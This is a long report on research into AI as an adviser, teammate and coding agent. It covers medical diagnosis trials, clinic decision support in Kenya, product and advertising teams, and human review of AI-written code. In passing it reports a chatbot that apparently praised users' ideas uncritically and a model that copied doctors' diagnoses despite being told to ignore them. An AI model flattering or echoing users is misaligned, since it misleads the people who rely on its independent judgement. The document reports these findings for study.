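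In Korea, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, and the software advises that radiologist. The same review describes AI-STREAM, a study in which radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI's marks and 5.01 when they did not. The recall rate did not change significantly. So advice to a single reader can help, at least when the task has one main question and the software is trained to answer it.

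### Why AI predictions did not help radiologists with chest X-rays

A large experiment on chest X-rays had a different result. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

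The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate. The radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but made confident radiologists less accurate.

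Someone who reasons perfectly with more information should never do worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the two opinions. They worked with odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form, their model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

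The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own (d), and counts only what the prediction adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (b < d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

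Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by four. She has already counted the shadow, so the right answer is still 20%. If she treats the prediction as new evidence, she gets odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. If she still treats it as new evidence but gives it only half its weight (b = 0.5), the odds double to 1 to 2, or 33%, which is closer to the right answer but less accurate than if she had ignored the prediction.

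Agarwal and colleagues proved that a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight would still benefit from its help, though less than she could. Counting the same evidence twice can leave her worse off than if she had worked without the AI. Telling doctors to trust the software more would correct the first mistake, which the radiologists reading knee scans made, but not the second. In the example above, it would make the radiologist's answer worse.

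They then calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction: a radiologist alone, the AI alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. Most cases went to a radiologist alone or the AI alone. Many more would have gone to a radiologist who can see the prediction if radiologists had combined the information correctly, so training could change how cases are divided. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar proposal from Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and doctors would read the others, seeing the AI's prediction only when unsure.

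No trial has tested the proposal itself. In the experiment, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and accuracy meant agreement with five other radiologists. The AI was an academic model from 2019 that gave only probabilities. A newer system that could read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage, and one that explained its findings might make double counting easier to avoid.

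### Language models in diagnosis

Chatbots do explain their answers, but an early trial with doctors was also disappointing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of them could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

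Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors gained little from the model because they did not know how to prompt it well, though the trial did not test this. The result does not cover every task doctors might give a chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that began at about the same time, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in cases with no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without.

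Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how doctors and the model worked together rather than the model itself. They used the same six cases and scoring, and instructed GPT-4 to work with doctors in a more structured way. The model and the doctor each analysed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

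| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| AI's opinion second | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with AI than without it in both orders. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. Neither group did better than the AI alone, so there was augmentation but no sign of synergy.

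The order also affected the AI. When doctors entered their own answers first, the model tended to repeat them, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had been given them and 3% when it had not. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may mistake partly copied answers for independent confirmation. The simplest remedy, which the trial did not include, would be to have the AI complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and to show the doctor the AI's analysis only after she has committed to her own.

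Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2023 result, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the doctors in the later trial also used such tools more often, with 39% already doing so at least once a week, compared with 16% in the earlier one. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary chatbot or the structured version would separate the two explanations. In the later trial, the scores without AI came from the first answers of doctors who then saw the AI's opinion, so part of that group's gain could come from having a second look at the case.

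A newer trial did find synergy, meaning that people and a language model together did better than either alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students knew much less than the doctors in the other trials. But with only three cases, the model's own score depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

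In all of these trials, someone had already questioned and examined the patient and written down the important details. Doctors spend much of their working day doing this, and a model that scores 87% on well-organised summaries might score lower on disorganised ones.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model during real consultations. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure.

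An early version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, gave advice when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt it to run in the background. Each time the clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the model checks the record so far. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red warning is one the clinician must read before going on. The clinician still makes the final decision. The timing of the advice mattered because clinicians found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

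*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. They may have become better clinicians or learned what to write to avoid the warnings. The researchers worked for Penda and for OpenAI, which makes the model.

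A later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Both groups saw patients at all 16 clinics, but in different proportions, and one clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

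Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. Using AI made no clear difference to how often feverish patients got antibiotics. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes both with and without AI.

Better plans may have made little difference because clinicians often did not follow the advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had to read this advice. They followed it in full 195 times, in part 573 times and not at all 232 times, and the panel considered most of these choices unjustified.

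The outcome was also hard to improve, because about 98% of patients did well without AI. If the tool had prevented a sixth of the failures, the rate would have fallen from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or 3 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more, so it rules out a large benefit but not a reduction of 3.

### Accuracy, time and patients' health

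Sorting has the strongest evidence of both raising accuracy and saving experts' work, though MASAI's radiologists also had the AI's marks to help them. The 2026 meta-analysis also found that dividing the labour was associated with better results. Sorting may work partly because it requires less judgement from the doctor. The rule for how many people read a scan is fixed in advance, whereas radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had to decide how much weight to give the AI's probability in each case. Advice can raise accuracy too, as it did in Korea's screening programme and in the trial of structured discussion, but none of the trials of advice that timed doctors showed a clear time saving.

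Most of these studies could not have found synergy, because they never measured the AI by itself. Among those with real patients, ScreenTrustCAD is the exception, and in that study one radiologist with the AI did only slightly better than the AI without a first reader. The lack of AI-only results matters most for working out how many scans still need a radiologist.

None of the trials has shown that patients live longer. MASAI comes closest because it measured interval cancers, but its researchers would need many more years to count deaths from breast cancer. PRAIM has counted the cancers found but not yet those missed, and the trials that used written cases had no patients to follow. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to look for a reduction in deaths and hospital admissions, but decided against it when simulations showed that they would need more than 100,000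 patients to detect a modest difference.

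## What happens when AI joins a team of people?

Most of the doctors in the medical trials worked alone with the AI, but many experts work in groups, where an AI can also change what colleagues tell one another, how they divide the work and whom they trust. At Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI wrote product proposals about as good as those written by pairs without it. But in a laboratory game, teams did worse after a machine replaced one of the players, even though the machine was the better player.

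### Product proposals at Procter & Gamble

The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) usually starts work on new products in small groups that mix research and development (R&D) staff with commercial staff. Between May and July 2024, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran one-day online workshops at P&G for their study *The Cybernetic Teammate*. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side. Most participants were strangers to their partners, so the pairs were teaming in Edmondson's sense. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming.

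Experts with business and technical backgrounds scored the proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or whether the writers had used AI. Proposals got more than three scores each, on average. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI.

| | Proposals | Quality | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
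| Pair | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

In one experiment, AI clearly helped people working alone, raising the quality of their proposals by about 10%. Pairs with AI scored only 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24), so the experiment doesn't clearly show that AI helped teams.

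The researchers used these two gains to estimate how much of a colleague's contribution the AI had replaced. If AI adds 0.15 for pairs, who already have a colleague, about 40% of the 0.37 gain for individuals probably comes from help that anyone could use. The other 60% would come from the AI doing what a colleague would otherwise have done. They call this split indicative, but it is very rough because the 0.15 is so uncertain.

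Pairs with AI look best at producing outstanding proposals, which P&G cared about most, with 15.0% of their proposals in the top tenth. But a pair uses two people's time. Two people who each work alone with AI write two proposals, each with a 7.7% chance of being in the top tenth. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%. On these figures, the company would gain little from pairing them, provided it could recognise the better proposal.

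AI also made proposals from the different professions more alike. Judges rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff market-focused ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to submit proposals that were either mostly technical or mostly commercial, which suggests that they often adopted one partner's view. Proposals from pairs with AI were more often in between.

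The researchers conclude that AI can carry knowledge between departments. It may also have led everyone towards a similar mix of technical and commercial ideas. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, and proposals written with AI were more alike than those written without it. The mix may therefore have come from the model, and the experiment cannot show whether a commercial manager who submitted a more technical proposal understood the technology any better. Judges saw no significant difference in how feasible the proposals were.

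People with little experience of product development also did much better with AI. Those who worked alone with it scored 0.32 higher than similar people without it. Pairs without AI gained about as much from working together when at least one partner was experienced, but almost nothing when neither was.

### Better ideas, but no better at choosing

Participants first wrote five ideas, then chose one and developed it into a full proposal. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas and left the gap between the best and the worst about the same. It did not help people choose. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI and 20% for a random pick. Those with AI still developed better ideas on average because they chose from a better set.

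The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have praised whatever participants showed it, whereas a colleague would have objected. People may also find it harder to judge ideas they did not think up. The experiment tested neither explanation. Some participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose, so the result reflects people's judgement after using AI and provides little evidence of how well the model could have chosen.

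Nobody knows yet whether the proposals rated higher in the one-day workshop will become better products. Participants who used AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety than people working alone without it, but this difference could fade as people get used to the tool. A day is too short to show whether an R&D specialist who asks a chatbot about customers will stop talking to the commercial department, or what specialists in both departments will have forgotten after a few years. The pairs met on video calls, so established teams might respond differently.

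The model was also much weaker than current ones, and it responded only when prompted. A newer model might produce better ideas, or judge them well enough to make up for people's poorer choices. The researchers did not have the AI write proposals by itself, so they could not test for synergy. Since so many participants kept most of its text, the model alone might have scored about as well as they did. P&G gave money to the researchers' institute at Harvard, and one of the researchers had previously consulted for the company.

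### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

Unlike P&G's chatbot, which only responded to questions, the AI agent that Ju and Aral (2025) tested in *Collaborating with AI Agents* could act without being asked. They had 2,234 people from an online panel make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, each randomly assigned to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Both partners could chat, edit the text, choose stock images and generate new ones in a shared workspace. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to choose whether to act, and the agent could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human until the 40-minute session ended, but about 95% of those with an agent worked it out.

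People working with an agent submitted 50% more ads per person than people in human pairs, but a human pair contains two people. If each member of a human pair makes four ads, the pair makes eight, while a person with an agent makes six. The agent therefore replaced only part of a human partner's output. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, and a person alone might also have made six ads in the same time. In that case, the agent added nothing and the members of human pairs slowed each other down.

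Participants sent the agent 56% more messages than people sent to human partners. More of these messages were about the task, such as suggestions and instructions, and fewer were social or emotional. Participants also edited the text themselves far less often, and the agent wrote 58% of it on average, compared with 50% for a human partner. When somebody praised the agent's work, it wrote more of the text over the next few minutes, but praise had no such effect between people.

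Human pairs whose share of social messages was ten percentage points higher produced about 0.4 more ads per person. Among people working with an AI agent, those with a higher share of social messages produced about as many ads, but their text and images were rated lower. Ju and Aral argue that friendly conversation builds trust between people, which helps them coordinate, but does not help with an AI. That is plausible, and it would limit how far Edmondson's advice applies to working with AI. But Ju and Aral did not randomly assign how much people chatted, so there could be other explanations. A human pair that is working quickly may have more time to chat, and people who are good at using AI may give it more instructions, which would lower their share of social messages.

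A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Ads made by people with agents scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images. Ju and Aral think that the model wrote well but could not judge which picture would appeal to people, while two humans could argue over pictures until they found one they both liked. As at P&G, texts produced with AI were more alike. This may hurt an advertiser who tests many versions to see what works, even if the average version improves.

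Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads made with agents did as well as those made by two people. The estimated difference in clicks ranged from about 6% fewer to 4% more, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

Ju and Aral nevertheless argue that AI produced a real gain that doesn't show in the overall result. Across all the ads, each extra point of text quality went with about 3.5% more clicks, so the agents' 0.32 points should bring about 1% more. With an average click rate of 0.14%, that is roughly 15 more clicks for every million times an ad appears. This estimate assumes that the better text caused the extra clicks, but Ju and Aral did not vary the text separately from the rest of the ad. The overall comparison is more reliable because it rests on random assignment. An agency would mainly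 save on labour, if a second person's time is worth more than the extra ads that person would have made.

### A better player makes a worse team

At P&G and in the advertising experiment, a person could read and reject what the AI had written. People have less time to do this when everyone is moving at once. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2023) studied that situation with a Nintendo game in which players collect ingredients from a table. Two teams of two shared a screen, and each pair of teams made up a "firm". Players had to work with their partners and avoid bumping into the other team.

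Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, gives the main results of an experiment in which 110 teams played twelve rounds of a game. After the sixth round, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI player. In individual play, the AI had collected 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only 3% of people had done better.

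In the first round after the AI replaced one of the two people on a team, teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than unchanged teams. If players' scores simply added up, the switch would have raised an average team's total by 9%, from 12.8 ingredients a round to 13.9. The loss halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last, totalling about three ingredients over all six rounds.

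A coordination loss is the difference between what the members' separate abilities should produce and what they produce together. In the game it had at least two causes, one of which was that people could no longer predict one another's movements as well. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that with an AI on the team, people bumped into others more often. After six rounds together, a player knows roughly which side of the table her partner will go to. When a machine replaces him, she has to watch where it goes, which leaves her less attention for everyone else.

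Motivation was the other factor. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that people with an AI partner felt less sociable, trusted their team less and put in less effort, even though the team shared any bonus. In surveys, 84% of participants said they preferred human partners.

Because any change of partner could upset a team's habits, the researchers also brought new human players into some teams at random, as an earlier summary of *Super Mario Meets AI* explains. According to Kogut, unlike a new human player, the AI also disrupted the all-human team playing alongside, and those neighbouring teams accounted for half of the firms' total loss in the first round.

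The loss occurred mainly in teams of low or medium skill. Highly skilled teams collected slightly more ingredients with the AI, and Kogut advises managers to pair AI only with their best workers. The P&G results suggest that this advice doesn't hold for a chatbot, since people with little relevant experience also gained a great deal from it. Skill probably matters more when a person has to adapt to the machine in seconds.

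A similar problem arose in a more realistic simulation, described in the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report written with military teams in mind. Two people and a software "teammate" operated a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in simple English, but it did not anticipate what the others needed to know. They had to ask for information that a good human colleague would have volunteered, which delayed their work on targets. The people then began to behave the same way, and coordination broke down across the whole team. In the same study, software that coordinated well subtly coached the others to do so too.

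Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) reviewed research of this kind in *AI-teaming* and found that teams with an AI member usually communicated, coordinated and performed worse than all-human teams. In one simulated emergency, mixed teams did worst and all-AI teams did best. Much of this research used older or simulated AI, and Schmutz and colleagues point out that many of the "teammates" would be better described as tools. The game's AI was also limited because players could not tell it where to go, whereas people in the advertising experiment could write an instruction and see the agent carry it out.

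The game and the P&G workshop can be compared directly because AI took a colleague's place in both. At P&G, the quality score was 0.24 with a human partner and 0.37 with an AI, so the switch did not lower quality on average. In the game, the same switch lowered performance by 8% at first. The main reason for the difference is probably that partners in the game depended more closely on each other from moment to moment. A useless suggestion at P&G wasted a few seconds of reading, while a wrong guess about the machine's next move in the game caused a collision. This fits Thompson's idea that work in which people constantly adjust to each other is the hardest to coordinate. But the two experiments also differed in the AI, the participants and the task, so the comparison is only suggestive. The game's losses lasted only a few minutes, and the adjustment might take far longer in an operating theatre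 or an aircraft.

### Speaking up in intensive care

Intensive-care staff have to coordinate quickly and also reason aloud about what is wrong with the patient. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses treating simulated patients with the help of an AI. They recorded when team members sought information from the AI or from one another, when they came up with new explanations for the patient's condition, and when they spoke up with a concern or suggestion.

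Consulting the AI was associated with more new explanations and more speaking up, but only in the better-performing teams. Asking a colleague for information was associated with fewer new explanations and less speaking up, regardless of how well the team performed.

One possible reason is that the AI's answer gives a junior nurse something to point to when she disagrees with a doctor. In a weaker team, people might read the answer and keep it to themselves. But the study does not show that consulting the AI made anyone speak up, because Bienefeld and colleagues observed the teams without assigning any of them to use the AI more or less. A confident team might both consult the AI and speak freely, and staff who already suspect an unusual diagnosis have more reason to look something up. The study does suggest that giving every team the same AI will not make them all discuss its answers.

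Staff also have to think of asking the AI for information. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that people in teams with an AI fall back on short, task-focused exchanges, so relevant information in the system may never come up. It recommends training clinicians to request this information and then question it. Participants in the advertising experiment also kept to the task, but they wrote more messages, perhaps because their agent often wrote to them first.

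### When the AI makes mistakes

In *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, Seth and Edmondson (2026) extend Edmondson's earlier work to teams that use AI. They argue that an AI's errors create "trust ambiguity", in which people become unsure of both the AI's output and their own judgement.

Teams may find it harder to learn from an AI's mistakes than from a colleague's. When an analyst gets a sales forecast wrong, the team can ask her why. She might say that she forgot a public holiday, and everyone then knows what to check next time. An AI may give no reason for a wrong forecast, or a reason that has little to do with how it produced the number, so the team cannot tell whether last month's forecasts were wrong too. The person who passed the forecast on may also wonder whether she should have noticed the mistake, and may prefer not to mention it. Seth and Edmondson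 argue that this interferes with the joint sense-making and accountability that human teams normally rely on.

Most of their advice is the same as Edmondson's for other kinds of teaming, such as experimenting and admitting mistakes. They also want leaders to agree in advance on how to handle failures with AI, and to keep people in contact with each other.

The article opens with a scenario of a team whose performance seems to decline after it adopts AI, and its published summary mentions no data, so its argument is a hypothesis. Parts of it fit the experiments. P&G staff who used AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth, even though their proposals were better on average, and players in the video game trusted their teams less after a machine joined. But the P&G participants also felt more enthusiastic, and neither experiment linked the loss of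 confidence to particular errors. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving some teams an AI that makes mistakes and others one that does not, then comparing how openly the teams discuss their work and how much they learn over several weeks.

### Should anyone call the AI a teammate?

Researchers disagree about whether such systems should be called "teammates". The National Academies committee defended the word in 2022. It defined a team much as Lou and colleagues do, and saw no reason why software could not fill a role in one. In its view, the word does not imply that the AI is human or has equal status, because people and dogs also make good teams. Nor does it mean giving up control, since one team member can command the others. The committee advised against giving AI human-like features, which it considered misleading. It wanted to keep the word so that designers could draw on decades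 of research on teams, for instance by considering whether software sends information before anyone asks.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to calling AI a "teammate". He argues that designers who think of a computer this way imitate people instead of using what machines do differently, and that the word obscures who is responsible for the result. He prefers to describe even very capable systems as tools under human control. The philosophers Katie Evans and Scott Robbins and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson object to the word "collaboration". They argue that collaborators have a similar standing and can each answer for what they do, whereas an AI system is a product that a company designed and sells.

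Both sides want people to stay in charge, so much of the dispute is about what calling AI a "teammate" leads people to do. If the committee is right, designers should get better results by giving the AI a clear role and teaching it and its human partners to coordinate. The aircraft simulation supports this, since the team's coordination depended on whether the software anticipated what the others needed. Schmutz and colleagues also cite a study in which coordination training improved human–AI teams, especially weak ones. A critic could reply that a good tool should also present information in time, and that designers can recognise this without calling it a teammate.

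If the critics are right, people who think of an AI as a colleague should work less well with it than people who think of it as a tool. Most of the experiments cannot test this. The P&G researchers conclude that their AI acted as a "cybernetic teammate", but participants used an ordinary chatbot, and their proposals would have been just as good if the researchers had called it a tool. In the video game experiment, the researchers compared a machine with a person, so the results don't show whether it matters what the machine is called.

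In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled what participants believed to be an AI teammate. Teams with this supposed AI still did worse than all-human teams, especially on hard tasks. Some of the losses in mixed teams may therefore come from what people expect of a machine. But no participants believed they were working with an AI tool, so the experiment cannot show whether describing the AI as a tool would have helped.

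The advertising experiment comes closer. People who recognised that their partner was an AI gave it more instructions and chatted less, and this businesslike style was associated with better ads. That favours the critics, although people chose their own style rather than being assigned one. Ju and Aral suggest a cleaner test, in which researchers tell some participants that their partner is an AI and leave the others to guess.

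One experiment did change only the label. Fortune (2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group gave participants the same document and attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Those who thought an AI employee had written it found fewer errors, felt less accountable for mistakes and were more likely to ask a colleague to check the document again. The critics would predict this result, and the document's quality cannot explain it. However, this is only one experiment on one task. Giving software a personal name and a job title also goes further than anything the National Academies committee recommended, and a company can follow the committee's advice about roles and coordination without doing so.

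## What happens when experts direct AI agents and review their work?

An expert who directs AI agents decides what to make, the agents make most of it, and she or a colleague checks the result. Software companies keep the best records of this arrangement, because their systems log every change to the code and every review. At one company, the number of changes per developer doubled in ten months, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

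### An agent works overnight

A coding agent starts from a description of the task in ordinary language. It inspects the existing code, edits files, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe asking an agent at Google to find ways of speeding up a program of about 205,000 lines and letting it run unattended for 11 hours. The program had nearly 17,000 automated tests, so the agent could check whether a change broke anything. The engineers then reviewed its proposals, accepting two and rejecting four. The run cut the time the program needs to prepare long sessions by about 40%. Google published the case to launch the model, so it is probably a flattering one, but even here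 the engineers rejected most of the agent's proposals.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells, and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction. This may be because experts give clearer instructions or because they bring larger tasks.

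### Why reviewing limits output

Suppose ten engineers have 300 working hours a week between them. A change takes five hours to write, and a colleague needs one hour to review it. If H is the hours available, w the human time spent writing each change and r the time spent reviewing it, the number of changes the team can finish is:

N = H / (w + r)

If a team has 300 working hours a week, and each change takes five hours to write and one to review, the team can finish 300 / 6 = 50 changes a week without agents. If agents do the writing and an engineer spends one hour instructing them on each change, the team can finish 150, and reviewing takes up half of its time instead of a sixth. If the instructions took no time, the team could finish 300, but faster agents could not raise that number because each change would still need an hour of review. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle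 that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) applies the same law to AI research, where training a large model takes months however quickly somebody writes the code.

Rejected work lowers the limit that reviewing sets on a team's output. If reviewers accept a third of the changes, as they did at Google, a team that reviews 300 changes a week gets 100 usable ones. A more reliable agent would therefore raise the team's output even if it worked no faster.

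When AI agents produce more changes than a team can review, the team can assign more reviewers, spend less time on each change, leave some changes unreviewed or have another AI review them. The company in the next study did all four.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound rather than typical of the industry.

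Active developers' average output more than doubled, from 21.2 proposed changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

How much of the increase AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. By their main estimate, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as she used it more, reaching 46% above its earlier level at the amount of use seen in April 2026. Two other methods, which compared users only with developers who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%,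 but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the repository (a collection of code) mattered more. Starting to use AI was associated with a 44% increase in output in repositories the company had created since 2022, but only a 12% increase in older ones, which could be due to chance.

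Reviewing did not keep up. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the study's percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
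| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments rose by a factor of 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Of the 210 extra changes, about 184 got either a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval does not prove neglect, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say. But engineers use comments to send work back with corrections, and each reviewer did hardly any more of this as the agents wrote more code.

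AI took over much of the remaining review work. The share of changes that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began to let software approve some changes. AI-written changes still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily spend 20% longer reading.

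He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold because there were many more changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These signs are reassuring but limited, because developers can reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and the study had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain. The company's target covered only merged changes, so managers who watched that number alone would have seen merged changes double but missed the change in who was reviewing the code.

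### Can AI do the reviewing?

Automated reviewers remove the limit on how many changes a team can review, but they may be more likely than people to make the same mistakes as each other. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 3.4% for two humans. Of the points that only an AI raised, 81.8% were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel did.

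An AI therefore adds a good deal to a group of human reviewers, more than a second AI adds to the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss the same fault only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 30%. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. The percentages for scientific papers may not apply to code, because a reviewer can run code. The risk of shared mistakes probably does apply, especially where similar models write and review the same change.

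### More code, but few more releases

The company in He and colleagues' study counted changes to the code, but customers benefit from a change only when it reaches them in a working product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software versions released to users by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

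If both increases occurred in the same projects, each release would have about 2.2 times as much coding activity behind it as before (2.8 / 1.3). Reviewing, testing and deciding what to release all take people's time and could explain part of the gap. Releases may also have become larger, or the agents may have written a lot of code of little value. The downloads give little support to the idea that releases became much better, though demand for software does not necessarily grow when developers can make more of it.

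The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues found no sign that developers had inflated their numbers, but they did not measure how much the extra code accomplished. A company that wants to know whether agents help its customers has to measure something that affects customers more directly than the number of pull requests.

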